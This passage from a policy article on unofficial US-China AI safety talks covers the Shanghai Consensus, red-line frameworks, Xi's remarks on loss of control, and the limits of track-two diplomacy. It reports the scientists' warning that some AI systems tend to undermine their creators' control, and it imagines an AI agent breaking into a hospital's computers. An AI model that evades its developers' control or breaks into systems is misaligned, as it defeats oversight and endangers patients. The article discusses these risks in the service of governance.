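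By their fourth meeting, in Shanghai in July 2025, the scientists were warning about existing AI systems. Their "Shanghai Consensus" states that some already show the ability and tendency to undermine their creators' control. Its signatories include the eminent computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao, the former vice minister Fu Ying, and Xue Lan, who heads Tsinghua's AI governance institute. The statement calls for safety assurances from developers, red lines from governments that others can verify, and more research on systems that are safe by design. No agreement between the US and Chinese governments contains such a red line.

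The statement may have influence through the people who signed it. Researchers from the Shanghai AI Laboratory signed it, and within days the laboratory released its framework with red lines for self-replication and deception. The framework must have been almost finished by then, so the statement can't have prompted it, but scientists from the same circle worked on both. Hinton also met a vice minister of science and Chen Jining, Shanghai's party secretary and a member of the Politburo. The official summaries mention safety but not the specific risks discussed.

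Experts can also reach China's main AI regulator, the CAC, through the World Internet Conference, which the CAC organises. In November 2025 some 40 Chinese and foreign experts wrote a proposal for the conference, calling for a UN-centred system for frontier risks, with cross-border early warning and emergency procedures that could halt a dangerous experiment. Concordia AI thought the proposal could shape the CAC's views, but found that the official summaries of the conference's main sessions barely mentioned AI.

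Steven Kelly of the Institute for Security and Technology and two colleagues may have strengthened Xi's concern about loss of control when they visited Shanghai and Beijing in April 2026, but they didn't introduce it. They spoke at two forums and met officials and company representatives privately. The timing of later events is weak evidence of their influence. Trump and Xi agreed to hold AI talks less than three weeks after they left, but Kelly and colleagues themselves note a press report, published during the visit, that AI was already on the summit agenda. In July, Xi spoke publicly of AI "loss of control", the first time he is known to have done so. But Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies writes in DigiChina that he had warned of loss of control from future technologies in general at a Politburo session in January.

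### What unofficial talks can't do

Scott Kennedy of CSIS, who takes part in an unofficial economic dialogue that includes AI, says such talks can buy time and prepare the ground. They cannot fill what he calls a vacuum of leadership, and they need some support from both governments to work. Some participants told NPR that the Trump administration engages with them less than earlier administrations did. An American delegation can return from Beijing with a good proposal and find that no one in Washington is responsible for reviewing it.

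The choice of participants also limits the unofficial talks. According to China-US Focus, most people in the unofficial AI dialogues work on foreign policy or defence, and few are technical or industry experts. The scientists' dialogues have the opposite mix, and their statements include little about how two governments that distrust each other would carry out the recommendations. Neither group can order a company to hold back a model or open its records.

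Unofficial talks can't handle an emergency either. If an American AI agent broke into a Chinese hospital's computer systems, a professor in Boston might reach a friend in Beijing faster than a diplomat could reach the right ministry. But the friend couldn't know whether the professor's information was complete, and would have no authority to tell the army or the police to wait.

Samm Sacks of New America, who joined several unofficial AI talks in China in the summer of 2026, found a sense of shared vulnerability there and thinks people speak more freely when they don't have to agree on anything public. She most wanted a signal from the top of both governments that the two countries should address AI safety together. Beran, now the incoming president of the National Committee, was also waiting for that signal. Before the September summit, she said the committee was working out how to start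 its next meeting from whatever the two presidents said.
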